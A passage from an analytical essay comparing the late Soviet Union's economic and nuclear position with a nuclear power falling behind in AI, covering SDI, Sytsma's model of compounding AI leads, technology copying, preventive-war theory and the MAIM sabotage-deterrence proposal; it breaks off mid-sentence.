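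A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat a shield. The proposals included faster-burning missiles, missiles that spun to spread a laser's heat, better decoys and weapons to destroy American satellites. The main package of anti-satellite work would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000.

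Podvig finds no evidence that the Soviet response to SDI added substantially to the country's economic burden. Because Soviet cost figures are unreliable, he relies mostly on what the industry built and tested. He also thinks SDI obstructed arms control and strengthened the people in Moscow who wanted confrontation. The Soviet side effectively dropped the issue of SDI at the Washington summit of 1987, but did not formally separate it from START until September 1989.

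SDI could still have influenced Gorbachev through the costs he expected it to impose. An American assessment in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* lists stopping it as one of his two main aims in arms control. The 1988 CIA estimate suggested that limits on SDI could spare Moscow "enormous amounts" of technical and industrial resources. In October 1986 Gorbachev warned the Politburo about being drawn into a new round of the arms race, of which SDI was an obvious part. Kataev's papers come from the defence industry, so they are better evidence about programmes than about Gorbachev's fears.

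SDI probably did little to hasten the retreat, because by the time Eastern Europe broke away in 1989, Soviet planners had outlined cheap countermeasures and no longer treated SDI as urgent. In 1985 and 1986, it probably gave Gorbachev another reason to want arms control but made an agreement harder to reach.

Worry about missile defences outlasted the Soviet Union. One of the countermeasures, a gliding warhead, flew in tests in 1990 and 2004. Long (2018), in *Red Glare*, also traces Russia's newer nuclear-powered weapons to Soviet history, and asks why a country with more than 1,500 deployed warheads would want them.

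### The nuclear share of the budget

The Soviet Union spent a small part of its military budget on the missiles that could destroy the United States. The CIA's 1978 *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects* compares their cost with that of two other large Soviet commitments.

| Soviet forces, 1967–77 | Share of defence spending | Growth compared with total defence spending |
|---|---|---|
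| Intercontinental nuclear attack forces | A little over 10% | Slower |
| Ground and front-line air forces facing NATO in central Europe | Less than 10% | About twice as fast |
| Forces along the Chinese border | A little over 10% | More than twice as fast |

Moscow was spending about as much to guard its border with China as to deter the United States, and spending on the border was growing much faster. Of the five branches of the armed forces, the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles, received the smallest share of the money for equipment and operations.

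The proportion was similar ten years later. In 1988 the CIA estimated that strategic offensive programmes took about 10 per cent of the military budget. The Soviet Union spent about as much again on strategic defences, which included air defence, the anti-missile system around Moscow and bunkers for its leaders. Conventional forces took most of the rest.

If the total defence burden was 15 per cent of output, the offensive nuclear forces cost about 1.5 per cent and the strategic defences another 1.5 per cent, leaving about 12 per cent for the rest of the military. Scrapping every intercontinental missile, missile submarine and heavy bomber would have saved 1.5 per cent of output, while halving the rest of the military would have saved 6 per cent.

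These figures may understate the nuclear cost. Research took more than a fifth of defence spending in the 1970s and is hard to divide between nuclear and conventional weapons. Missile programmes also used some of the country's best scientists and electronics, which were scarcer than the budget suggests. But a government that wanted only the ability to retaliate could have done without much of the air defence and many of the warheads. Even if the nuclear share was twice the CIA's figure, conventional forces would still have been the larger burden.

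The American agencies concluded that Gorbachev could make major savings within a few years only by cutting conventional forces. Their estimate used information up to 7 December 1988, the day Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet army by 500,000 men.

### Could the United States raise the price?

Each side's efforts to protect itself pushed up the other's costs. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) describes how the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s made Americans feel vulnerable and led to a massive American build-up. As American missiles became more accurate, Moscow moved towards mobile missiles. These cost much more to operate and maintain than missiles in silos, according to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1985).

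The American agencies also projected how the Soviet Union might respond to a working SDI. In the most expensive case, it would expand from about 10,000 intercontinental warheads to 18,000 by 1998. If costs rose in proportion, offensive nuclear forces would take up another 1.2 per cent of output. That would have hurt an economy that was hardly growing, but it was only a fifth of what Moscow could save by halving the rest of the military. The United States, with an economy about twice as large, could therefore make Soviet security more expensive but could not easily make it unaffordable.

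The arsenal was one of the last things to suffer from the economic crisis. In August 1991, the month of the failed coup, American agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would keep "powerful, survivable forces through the next decade". They expected economic trouble to have no appreciable effect on the production or deployment of strategic weapons, according to the CIA's *At Cold War's End*, which reprints their estimate. They were more worried about the break-up of the country. Five of the eight sites for early-warning radars were outside Russia, and some republics were withholding money from Moscow.

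Poverty weakened the arsenal after the collapse. In 2002 Russia's missile submarines made no patrols. Four years later *The End of MAD?*, by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's forces at normal peacetime readiness. It found that the United States would have a good chance of destroying every Russian weapon able to reach American territory. The finding depends heavily on surprise and on good information about where the mobile missiles are, and no American government would have known beforehand whether the result was right.

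Lieber and Press presented this as a new situation after decades of mutual vulnerability, so their model supports the view that the Soviet Union had a secure second strike before it collapsed. It also suggests that the order of events matters. The Soviet economy failed first, and the arsenal became more vulnerable afterwards, as submarines stayed in port and old missiles wore out. Russia put its first two new Topol-M missiles into silos in 1997, but its first mobile Topol-M regiment did not enter service until 2006. In the meantime, Russia depended largely on missiles the Soviet Union had already paid for.

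## Whether an AI lead would compound or spread

A nuclear power that fell behind in AI could get through several bad years with the weapons it already had, as Russia did after 1991. But if the gap kept widening, its arsenal would eventually weaken too. Its long-term security would therefore depend largely on whether it could catch up.

Followers have often caught up by copying the leader's inventions, buying its machines and hiring its engineers. Davidson's growth equation leaves this out, so in his model the larger economy always pulls away. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) includes both catching up and pulling away in one model and works out which would prevail. Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a lead that compounds until the follower can no longer contest it.

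### How a lead could feed on itself

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI systems are, and the deployment gap is how much more widely its economy uses them. The hardware gap covers chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. The capital gap covers all other machines and buildings. The technology, deployment and capital gaps together determine how much richer the leader is.

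A gap of one kind between the leader and the follower can widen the others. Better AI is worth using in more places, and wider use yields data and experience that improve the AI. Both raise the leader's income, which it can spend on data centres to run still more AI. Meanwhile, the follower narrows the gaps by copying, buying and building.

If hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the heart of the model once the leader's initial head start is over:

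yearly change in technology gap = β × deployment gap − f × technology gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − g × deployment gap

Here β is how much a bloc learns from using AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI encourages wider use. The rates at which the two gaps would fade on their own are *f* and *g*. The lead compounds if

β × ρ > f × g

Suppose *f* and *g* are both 0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing added to it. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.04, and the follower catches up. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the lead compounds, even though the technology is still leaking to the follower. In this second example the gaps, which Sytsma measures in logarithms, eventually double about every seven years. A twofold lead in income would become fourfold after seven years and sixteenfold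 after fourteen.

The technology gap might also be self-reinforcing, if better AI helps the leader build better AI faster than the follower can. AI researchers call a strong version of this an intelligence explosion. In the equations, *f* becomes negative, which makes the right side of the condition negative too, so any lead compounds.

A shortage of hardware changes the condition. The leader can then use only as much AI as its data centres can run, which might seem to help the follower. But a richer country can build more data centres. If μ is how strongly extra income feeds into hardware and *h* is the rate at which a hardware gap fades, the lead compounds if

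β × μ > f × (h − μ)

If *f* and *h* are again 0.2 and μ is 0.1, the lead compounds once β passes 0.2. Sytsma associates that μ with wartime mobilisation, in which a country puts about 10 per cent of its output into AI infrastructure each year. If μ is 0.003, which he associates with something like today's spending on cloud computing, β would have to exceed 13, far above the highest value he considers. Scarce hardware therefore keeps the lead from compounding unless the leader invests on an enormous scale.

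Sytsma also varies how quickly investors build factories and other capital to suit the new technology, which gives four cases.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | The lead compounds if β × ρ > f × g | The lead compounds if β × μ > f × (h − μ) |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | Technology, hardware and capital interact with delays, and the lead can still compound |

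### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the true values of these rates, so Sytsma used Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. He based some ranges on history. For example, smartphones took about four years to spread from 10 to 50 per cent of users, and a chip factory takes between two and a half and six and a half years to build. He found no precedent for β and ρ, so he drew values from 0 to 1.

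| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead fades | 21% |
| The lead compounds but stays below a hundredfold income gap after 20 years | 28% |
| The lead compounds and reaches a hundredfold income gap within 20 years | 51% |

About 79 per cent of the runs therefore ended in a decisive economic advantage, but the size of that advantage varied widely. To become a hundred times richer than an initially equal rival in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher after 20 years. That is a growth advantage of 1.3 points a year, close to the United States' lead over the Soviet Union before 1985. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive because the gap would keep widening, but the government falling behind would have decades to respond.

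The percentages also reflect the chosen ranges more than the likely future. Sytsma drew the technology gap's own growth rate from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely. Five eighths of that range is above zero, so in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs the technology gap grew on its own from the start, and the lead was bound to compound. Of these runs, 1,942 reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so, about 5 per cent. The main cause in 80 of those 82 was the leader's reinvestment in hardware, and in the other two it was learning from use. More than half of the 1,500 leads faded.

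A hundredfold gap in Sytsma's model thus depends almost entirely on AI speeding up AI research, and on the leader keeping much of the benefit. The top of his range, 0.50, rests on an estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency every six months and that automating the research would make this about four times as fast. He assumes that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. On these figures, the logarithmic gap grows by about 0.5 a year, whatever its size. In the model, however, a rate of 0.50 makes that gap grow by half its current size each year. The two match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that ratio, the model makes the lead grow faster than the estimate supports.

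With fast capital adjustment, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent. It hardly changed the share in which the lead faded, because in a linear model the head start affects the size of the gap but not whether it grows. In reality, a follower may catch up faster when it is further behind, since it has more to copy. Sytsma notes that some of the gaps that grow forever in the model would then become very large but stop growing.

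His most important assumption is that AGI perfectly replaces human labour. A shortage of people therefore never holds back the economy, and the weak links that Jones expects to slow growth do not exist in his model. In an appendix that relaxes this assumption, a lead in using AI adds less to income while people still do most of the work, but the effect approaches that of the main model as AI takes over. Weak links would therefore probably delay a decisive advantage more than prevent it, though they could prevent it if some essential tasks always needed people.

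The model also leaves out trade in goods, alliances, political resistance to AI, and AI systems that escape human control. Sytsma doesn't claim that a decisive economic advantage would let the leader coerce anyone. He treats that as a separate question, which depends partly on deterrence.

### Stopping a lead that has already opened

Sytsma went back to the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower act when the leader was five times as rich. He tested two policies. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of data centres. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold.

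| Policy | Technology gap feeds itself | Technology gap fades on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When a technological lead helps the leader widen it further, even strong denial usually fails, and in those failed runs it delays the hundredfold gap by an average of only 1.3 years. The policy slows the spread of AI through the leader's economy but doesn't stop the research that drives the lead. Acting earlier raises the success rate to about 25 per cent, but the rate falls quickly as the gap widens.

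Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response matters more than its force. His results support this for self-improving AI but less clearly otherwise. When the technology gap fades on its own, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, while weak denial often fails. The right-hand column is also based on only about 80 runs.

In practice, a real follower may lack powers that the follower in these simulations has. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, so if the United States is the leader, its rivals can't cut off its access. China has some leverage because the American chip designer Nvidia depends heavily on Chinese critical minerals, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* points out. Russia probably has much less. A follower without such leverage would have to rely on catching up.

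### The case for expecting AI to spread

In his Forethought essay, Davidson worries a lot about diffusion because the leader has to make each discovery from scratch, while others can start from the result. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. In AI, a competitor may need only a hint. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

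Selling AI also spreads some of the technology behind it. Foreign companies that pay to use a model can train their own systems on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works. A government could forbid such sales, but that would reduce its country's income and send customers to competitors.

Davidson's other reason is that AI needs physical resources and workers to work with. A country with AGI would have abundant thinking power, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers would still be in other countries. Suppose American AI systems advise a German factory on how to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots. If several American companies compete to sell the advice, the Germans might keep most of the profit. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing to happen outside the United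 States after AGI, even if the United States has a big lead.

This is a good argument against one country outgrowing the whole world, but it gives a nuclear-armed rival less reason to feel secure, because diffusion among the leader's allies could make the rival's position worse. If advanced robots spread through American allies such as Germany, Japan and South Korea but not through Russia, the result would resemble the Soviet bloc's isolation in the 1980s. China would again be harder to leave out, since American companies have a strong reason to sell to a country that does so much of the world's manufacturing.

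### Copying at human speed

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that technology would keep leaking, but too slowly to matter. He supposed that AI would make progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was during the Industrial Revolution, while people would still do the spying and leaking at an ordinary pace. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union still needed four years longer to build a bomb. If progress were ten times as fast, a four-year delay would leave a country as far behind as a 40-year delay would at the earlier pace.

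Kokotajlo thinks a great power of the industrial era could have conquered the rest of the world with a 30-year lead over it. At the faster pace, the equivalent lead would be about four months to three years. He put the chance that a single project could get that far ahead at 30 per cent or more. The project would have to keep its own discoveries secret while using everything others published, but it wouldn't have to invent more than everyone else combined. Britain tried and failed to stop its industrial technology from spreading, but Kokotajlo expects an AI laboratory to leak less than a whole economy.

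Automated research would strengthen this argument. In a laboratory with thousands of engineers, any of them might sell a secret, take a job with a competitor or reveal too much at a conference. If AI systems did the research, only a few people might understand the newest methods, leaving a foreign intelligence service with hardly anyone to recruit. The leader could also use its AI to defend its computers against hackers.

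But a follower with good AI could copy faster too. Taking apart a foreign robot is a research task, and AI that speeds up invention should also speed up imitation. The reply works best if the follower has no comparable AI, or if progress is so fast that AI a few months behind is nearly useless for copying. It also deals only with secrets, so it doesn't cover what customers learn from the products of a company that hides its methods but sells everywhere.

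A secretive leader is also vulnerable to theft, because a finished AI model is a file that can be copied. A thief would have a working system without needing to understand how it was built. Running it would still take a great many chips, so the leader has a strong reason to control hardware as well as secrets.

### Why copied chips kept the Soviet Union behind

The Soviet Union is a test of how far a country can get by stealing and copying technology. In September 1985 Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent out copies of a US government paper on how the Soviets acquired Western technology (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, 1985). The paper describes a shopping list that the Military-Industrial Commission managed for weapons designers. The commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for single samples and documents, and in a typical year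 it obtained 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment and about 100,000 documents. Over roughly a decade, Soviet buyers and spies also acquired more than 2,500 pieces of equipment for making microelectronics.

Some of this was very useful. By the Soviets' own estimate, documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them five years of development. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor so closely that they put its number in their own product code. A panel of the National Academies judged the Soviet effort "massive, well financed, and frequently effective". Washington had a reason to stress Soviet successes in the paper that Gates sent out, because it published the paper to win support for tighter controls. But the paper's claim that the Soviets had narrowed the gap in nearly all key technologies matches a secret American estimate from 1983, released in the CIA's *Declassification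 Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*. The estimate put Soviet military technology about five years behind in general and up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing.

The best measurement of what theft can achieve comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared the information that East German agents sent home between 1970 and 1989 with productivity in different industries. They found that without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The Soviet economy, at the rate it was falling behind the American one, would have taken about 14 years to lose that much ground. Espionage therefore delayed East Germany's relative decline considerably, but the country still fell far behind.

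Copying American computers didn't let the Soviet bloc catch up. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three to five years in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic disks. The Soviet bloc had modelled its main line of large computers, called Ryad, on IBM's. Each of the first two Ryad generations arrived seven or eight years after the IBM originals, so the lag didn't grow, but it didn't shrink either. A copier can't begin until there is something to copy, and by the time it finishes, the leader has built something better. If computing power doubles every two years, a lag of seven or eight years means machines with roughly a tenth of the power.

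The Soviets, for example, bought a factory from Japan to make plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory that withstands radiation well. The Japanese company handed over the plant in December 1976, the year it stopped making the product itself. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months because Soviet metals were too poor.

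The Soviets also made far fewer chips, so they gained less of the learning that Sytsma represents with β. Companies in the non-communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. American manufacturers said that large production runs quickly exposed faulty steps in their process. A Soviet plant with small runs took longer to find its mistakes, so it went on making worse chips. The historian Chris Miller told Big Think that the Soviets lacked both America's vast civilian market and its international supply chains. He said they succeeded in copying, but that "copying left them behind the curve".

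Secrecy made matters worse. Soviet institutes often duplicated work they weren't allowed to know about, and some officials feared that more computers would weaken the state's control of information. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of Soviet technology imports, found that Soviet industry learned well from foreign technology in military and other priority sectors, where its skills were already high, but poorly in the lagging sectors that bought most of it. Glitz and Meyersson found something similar in East Germany, where spying helped most in industries already close to the West German level.

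All this makes it hard to tell how much Western export controls achieved. From 1949, a committee of Western governments called CoCom restricted sales of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc, and computers were one of its main concerns, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. The Soviets got only about a third of the technology they sought each year, so the controls and Western security probably kept some of it from them. But according to the Hoover Institution, even studies designed to measure the controls' effect on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence that they had any, and analysts mostly blame failures inside the Soviet Union. If Soviet factories couldn't make good use of the equipment they had, more of it might not have helped much.

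A country that absorbs technology well has more to lose from export controls, so the Soviet precedent is a poor guide to China. According to CFR, about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States and has the large civilian market that the Soviet Union lacked.

### The gap in late 2026

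In December 2026 the strongest publicly available AI models are American, and the best Chinese models trail them by some months. The leading laboratories also have better systems that they haven't released, so outsiders can't measure the gap exactly, but it is far smaller than the seven or eight years by which Soviet computers trailed IBM's. China's leading laboratories let anyone download many of their models, so a country that the United States has cut off, such as Russia, can use AI that is only somewhat behind the frontier.

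A country that leads in building AI may not lead in using it. CFR cites a Microsoft study in which the United States ranked 24th in the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were near the top, though neither has built models that rival the American ones. This challenges Sytsma's assumption that the bloc with better AI also spreads it faster at home. However, the study counted users, and a few large companies that automated their factories and laboratories might matter more to growth than millions of people using chatbots for everyday tasks.

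American export controls on AI chips restrict the hardware that China would need to catch up. Nvidia dominates the world market for these chips, as CFR notes, so a Chinese laboratory can't easily replace them. If a chip shortage doubled the time between a laboratory's major releases from six months to twelve, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. This would add three months to the laboratory's lag, assuming each new model was still as close to the frontier on its release day. The lag would grow further if the shortage also made the models worse.

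A few extra months of lead matter little at today's pace of progress but could matter a great deal if AI were speeding up its own development. The fourfold speed-up behind the top of Sytsma's range is a projection of what automated research would achieve, so it isn't evidence of how much AI speeds up research today.

Even a clear speed-up in American laboratories would not be enough to show that their lead would grow. If Chinese laboratories got the same boost from their own slightly older models, research would speed up in both countries, and the lag in months might stay the same or even shrink. The technology gap would feed itself, in Sytsma's sense, only if being a few months ahead made a laboratory's research noticeably faster than that of the laboratory behind.

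## Whether a nuclear power would accept being outgrown within a few years

If an AI lead kept growing, a nuclear-armed state that was falling behind would have to decide what to do about it while its missiles still worked. The Soviet leadership faced a similar decision and chose to retreat, but it had time to get used to the idea. If Soviet growth slowed sharply in the mid-1970s, as Brooks and Wohlforth think, Moscow had a little over a decade before it made deep cuts in its forces and gave up control of Eastern Europe.

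### From a decade to a few months

Before 1985, the Soviet economy was shrinking relative to the American one at a rate of about a tenth per decade. The table shows how long other laggards would take to lose a tenth. The second row uses the growth rates that AI experts gave Karger and colleagues for a world of rapid progress. The last two rows use doubling times that Davidson considers plausible after AGI, and assume that the laggard keeps growing at 3 per cent a year.

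| Leader's growth | Laggard loses a tenth of its relative size in about | Its relative size halves in about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point faster than the laggard, as before 1985 | 10 years | 70 years |
| 5.3 per cent a year, against 3 per cent | 5 years | 30 years |
| Output doubles every two years | 4 months | 2 years |
| Output doubles every year | 2 months | 1 year |

Copying would probably raise the laggard's own growth, so the last two rows are close to a worst case.

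Statistical offices publish output figures quarterly, so in the fastest case the laggard would lose more than a tenth of its relative size before its economists saw any figures. It could also use satellites to photograph new power stations and data centres, but its leaders would have to act on a forecast.

Moscow took years to agree on a response, including about three in which Gorbachev tried conventional remedies that failed. A country that began with 57 per cent of its rival's output and lost three years this way would end up with 22 per cent if the rival's output doubled every two years, and 8 per cent if it doubled every year. Retreating is slow too. The last Russian troops left Germany in 1994, four years after unification.

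Speed could also make agreement easier. Soviet officials could explain away a slightly low growth rate for a long time, but nobody could do that with a rival that doubled its output in a year. In March 2020 many governments shut down large parts of their economies within weeks because they could see the danger from COVID-19. But they expected the shutdowns to be temporary, whereas a state that was falling behind would be deciding whether to accept a lower rank permanently.

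Karl Mueller, whose chapter in the Perry World House collection covers averting attacks on AI projects, expects major economies and armed forces to need more than a few years to absorb AGI. He also argues that leaders' beliefs about the pace matter more than the pace itself. A government that expects to be left behind could attack years before that happens, and its forecast could be wrong.

### Why Moscow did not fight

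A war is preventive when a state fights now because it expects to be in a worse position later. Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) traces both world wars and seven earlier ones to great powers in decline. He argues that the danger grows when decline looks deep and inevitable. A declining state usually attacks only when it has clear military superiority, but if there are only two great powers, it may attack when it is merely equal or even somewhat weaker.

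By these criteria the Soviet Union of the 1980s should have been dangerous. It was one of two great powers, roughly equal in military strength, and its leaders had come to see its economic decline as lasting. The most obvious reason it did not attack is that the United States would have retaliated and destroyed everything the war was meant to save. The threat of retaliation deters an attack however fast the leader grows, as long as both sides' arsenals can survive a first strike. That deterrence would weaken if the laggard believed that a few more years of AI progress would let the leader disarm it, because waiting would no longer be safe.

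Soviet leaders also never reached a point at which they had to fight or lose. Their economy fell behind gradually, and Eastern Europe left country by country. Destroying any one American factory or laboratory would not have restored Soviet growth. A fast AI transition could give a laggard both a target, such as a huge new data centre, and a date, such as the day the centre starts training an AI that can do its own research. Once AI had spread into thousands of factories, the leader's economy would be as hard to stop by force as the American economy was in 1985. The temptation to attack would therefore be greatest early on, when intervention is also most likely to succeed in Sytsma's simulations. But at that stage the laggard would have the least evidence that it was going to lose.

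Gorbachev could also hope for a tolerable future in which his country would trade with the West and share a common European home. Copeland's later book, *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), argues that states tend to stay moderate when they expect trade to grow and may fight when they expect a rival to cut them off. Law & Liberty's *How should we assess the democratic way of war on Memorial Day?*, a review of his work, cites the late Soviet Union as a state that became more conciliatory because it hoped for trade. A Responsible Statecraft article about his research on American foreign policy says that the lifting of American sanctions played a crucial role in helping Gorbachev end the Cold War.

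Japan is his main example of the opposite. Replying to critics of the book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), Copeland imagines a country whose output rises from 100 to 110 through trade, then falls to 85 when a partner cuts it off. It may climb back to 100 within five years, but its rivals may have reached 115 to 130 by then. He applies this to Japan's loss of American oil in 1941. Japan's leaders first tried three rounds of diplomacy, and moved decisively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not give way.

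Davidson thinks a country that hopes to outgrow its rivals peacefully could probably succeed only by keeping its technology to itself, but on Copeland's theory that policy is the most likely to make a rival fight. Losing access to the newest chips is less urgent than losing oil, because a country would keep its existing forces, whereas a navy without fuel soon stops moving. But the rival might still conclude that it had nothing to gain by waiting.

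The historical evidence for this theory is weaker than Copeland suggests. By his count, trade expectations help explain 65 per cent of 40 episodes between 1790 and 1991. Benjamin Fordham objects in the roundtable that Copeland looks mainly at crises, wars and the years leading up to them. That leaves out rivals who stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896, when America was overtaking Britain. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) also describes large and rapid economic shifts between states as "exceedingly rare", so there are few cases for testing whether the speed of a shift matters.

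A nuclear power falling behind today would know that Gorbachev's hopes ended in the collapse of his country, which Vladimir Putin called a geopolitical catastrophe in 2005. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites Amodei's "eternal 1991" as the kind of language that gives Russia and China good reason to fear an American lead in AI. A government that expects to end like the Soviet one has much less reason to accept decline quietly.

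### How fast is too fast to bargain?

War wastes things both sides want, so a declining state and a rising one should usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how a rapid shift in power can prevent such a deal. The rising state can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it will be tempted to break the promise. The declining state foresees this and may fight before it becomes weaker.

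In the simplest version of the model, the declining state prefers war if

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where *Δ* is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war from one round of bargaining to the next, and *d* is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. The formula assumes that both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. If a war would destroy 10 per cent of the prize, the declining state fights when the other side's chance of winning jumps by more than about 11 percentage points. A jump of 30 points in one round would therefore lead to war. If the same 30 points came in ten steps of 3, the rising state could make enough concessions along the way to keep the peace.

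The key factor is therefore how much power shifts in the time two governments need to reach and carry out a deal. The START talks began in 1982 and produced a treaty in 1991. A lagging state whose relative size was halving every year or two could not wait nine years for a treaty.

The formula also shows why nuclear war is an unlikely response. No shift in power, however fast, would make it rational to start a war that destroyed half of the prize or more, because *Δ*, a change in probability, would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. A limited attack that destroyed only 5 per cent of the prize would be rational in response to a shift of just over 5 percentage points. By Powell's logic, sabotage is therefore more likely than an all-out attack, although a limited attack could escalate.

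If Fearon is right that even a huge economic lead would not let a country conquer a nuclear rival, *Δ* might stay close to zero for core interests. If the lagging state's leaders agreed, they would have little to prevent except the loss of allies and distant positions.

### Deterring a rival's AI with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence that includes limited attacks on AI projects. It argues that a state making a bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. The paper calls this system mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

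The rivals would begin with espionage. They might then use hackers or bribed insiders to secretly spoil the AI's training, and later move to overt cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. If these failed, they could fire missiles at the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states are already in this situation, whether or not they recognise it, because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states agree on what each level of attack would mean, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

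MAIM is meant to let rivals grow peacefully. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave ordinary AI services alone and compete by using AI to build up their own economies. But they also expect countries with more AI chips to be able to outcompete others economically, so a state with fewer chips could fall far behind even if everyone followed the rules. That state might then broaden its definition of a destabilising project to include the data centres behind its rival's growth. The rival would have trouble proving it wrong, since the same chips can run factories or train more powerful AI.

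Hendrycks and colleagues also write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Moscow accepted a large disadvantage in computers for decades, so a superpower may tolerate a technological gap that it doesn't expect to threaten its survival. Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that superintelligence would threaten a rival's survival whether or not its owner kept control of it. This is a better argument for sabotaging a superintelligence project than for sabotaging a faster-growing economy.

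Deterrence by sabotage would also require each side to be able to see what the other is building and to sabotage it, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). A laggard could lose both abilities as the leader used AI to secure its networks and hunt for spies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence because it would slow both sides, but warns that it would become dangerously unstable if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working and only the threat of missile strikes was left. The faster the leader pulled ahead, the sooner this could happen.

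A commentary from the Lowy Institute argues that deterrence won't hold, because the first country to deploy AGI would gain so much that both rivals would rush out unsafe systems. Leaders may see it that way, but the argument depends on the winner gaining almost everything. The winner would gain much less if the loser's nuclear weapons still protected its territory and government.

Mueller examines how a state could avert such attacks by protecting its AI industry, threatening retaliation or reassuring its rivals. The American AI industry is so large and spread out that a few small strikes would not cripple it, but an attack that costs almost nothing may be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry in return might not work either. Like a chess player giving up a rook to take a queen, in Mueller's comparison, a losing state might accept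 that damage in order to do greater damage to its rival.

He also thinks China might have no interest in sabotage. It could let American companies make the expensive discoveries, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to use faster. Sabotage would slow the research that China was hoping to exploit. This strategy is only attractive to a country that is good at adopting new technology, as China is and the Soviet Union was not.

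### The trap for the leader

Katzke and Futerman argue that the way a lagging state might react is a reason not to race. Advocates of an American race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. They might hope that a limited cyber or conventional attack would not bring nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who were behind regularly started a direct military conflict.

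The United States could avoid this danger if it could hide the project, or if its rivals did not understand the stakes or thought they could win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman think each of these is unlikely or dangerous. Rivals could keep up if the project leaked, and would have more reason to attack if it did not.

They conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected the other to do so. Their example gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their printed table gives the racer 0 and the other country 2, but their argument needs these two numbers the other way round. With that correction, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the other country will also hold back is greater than

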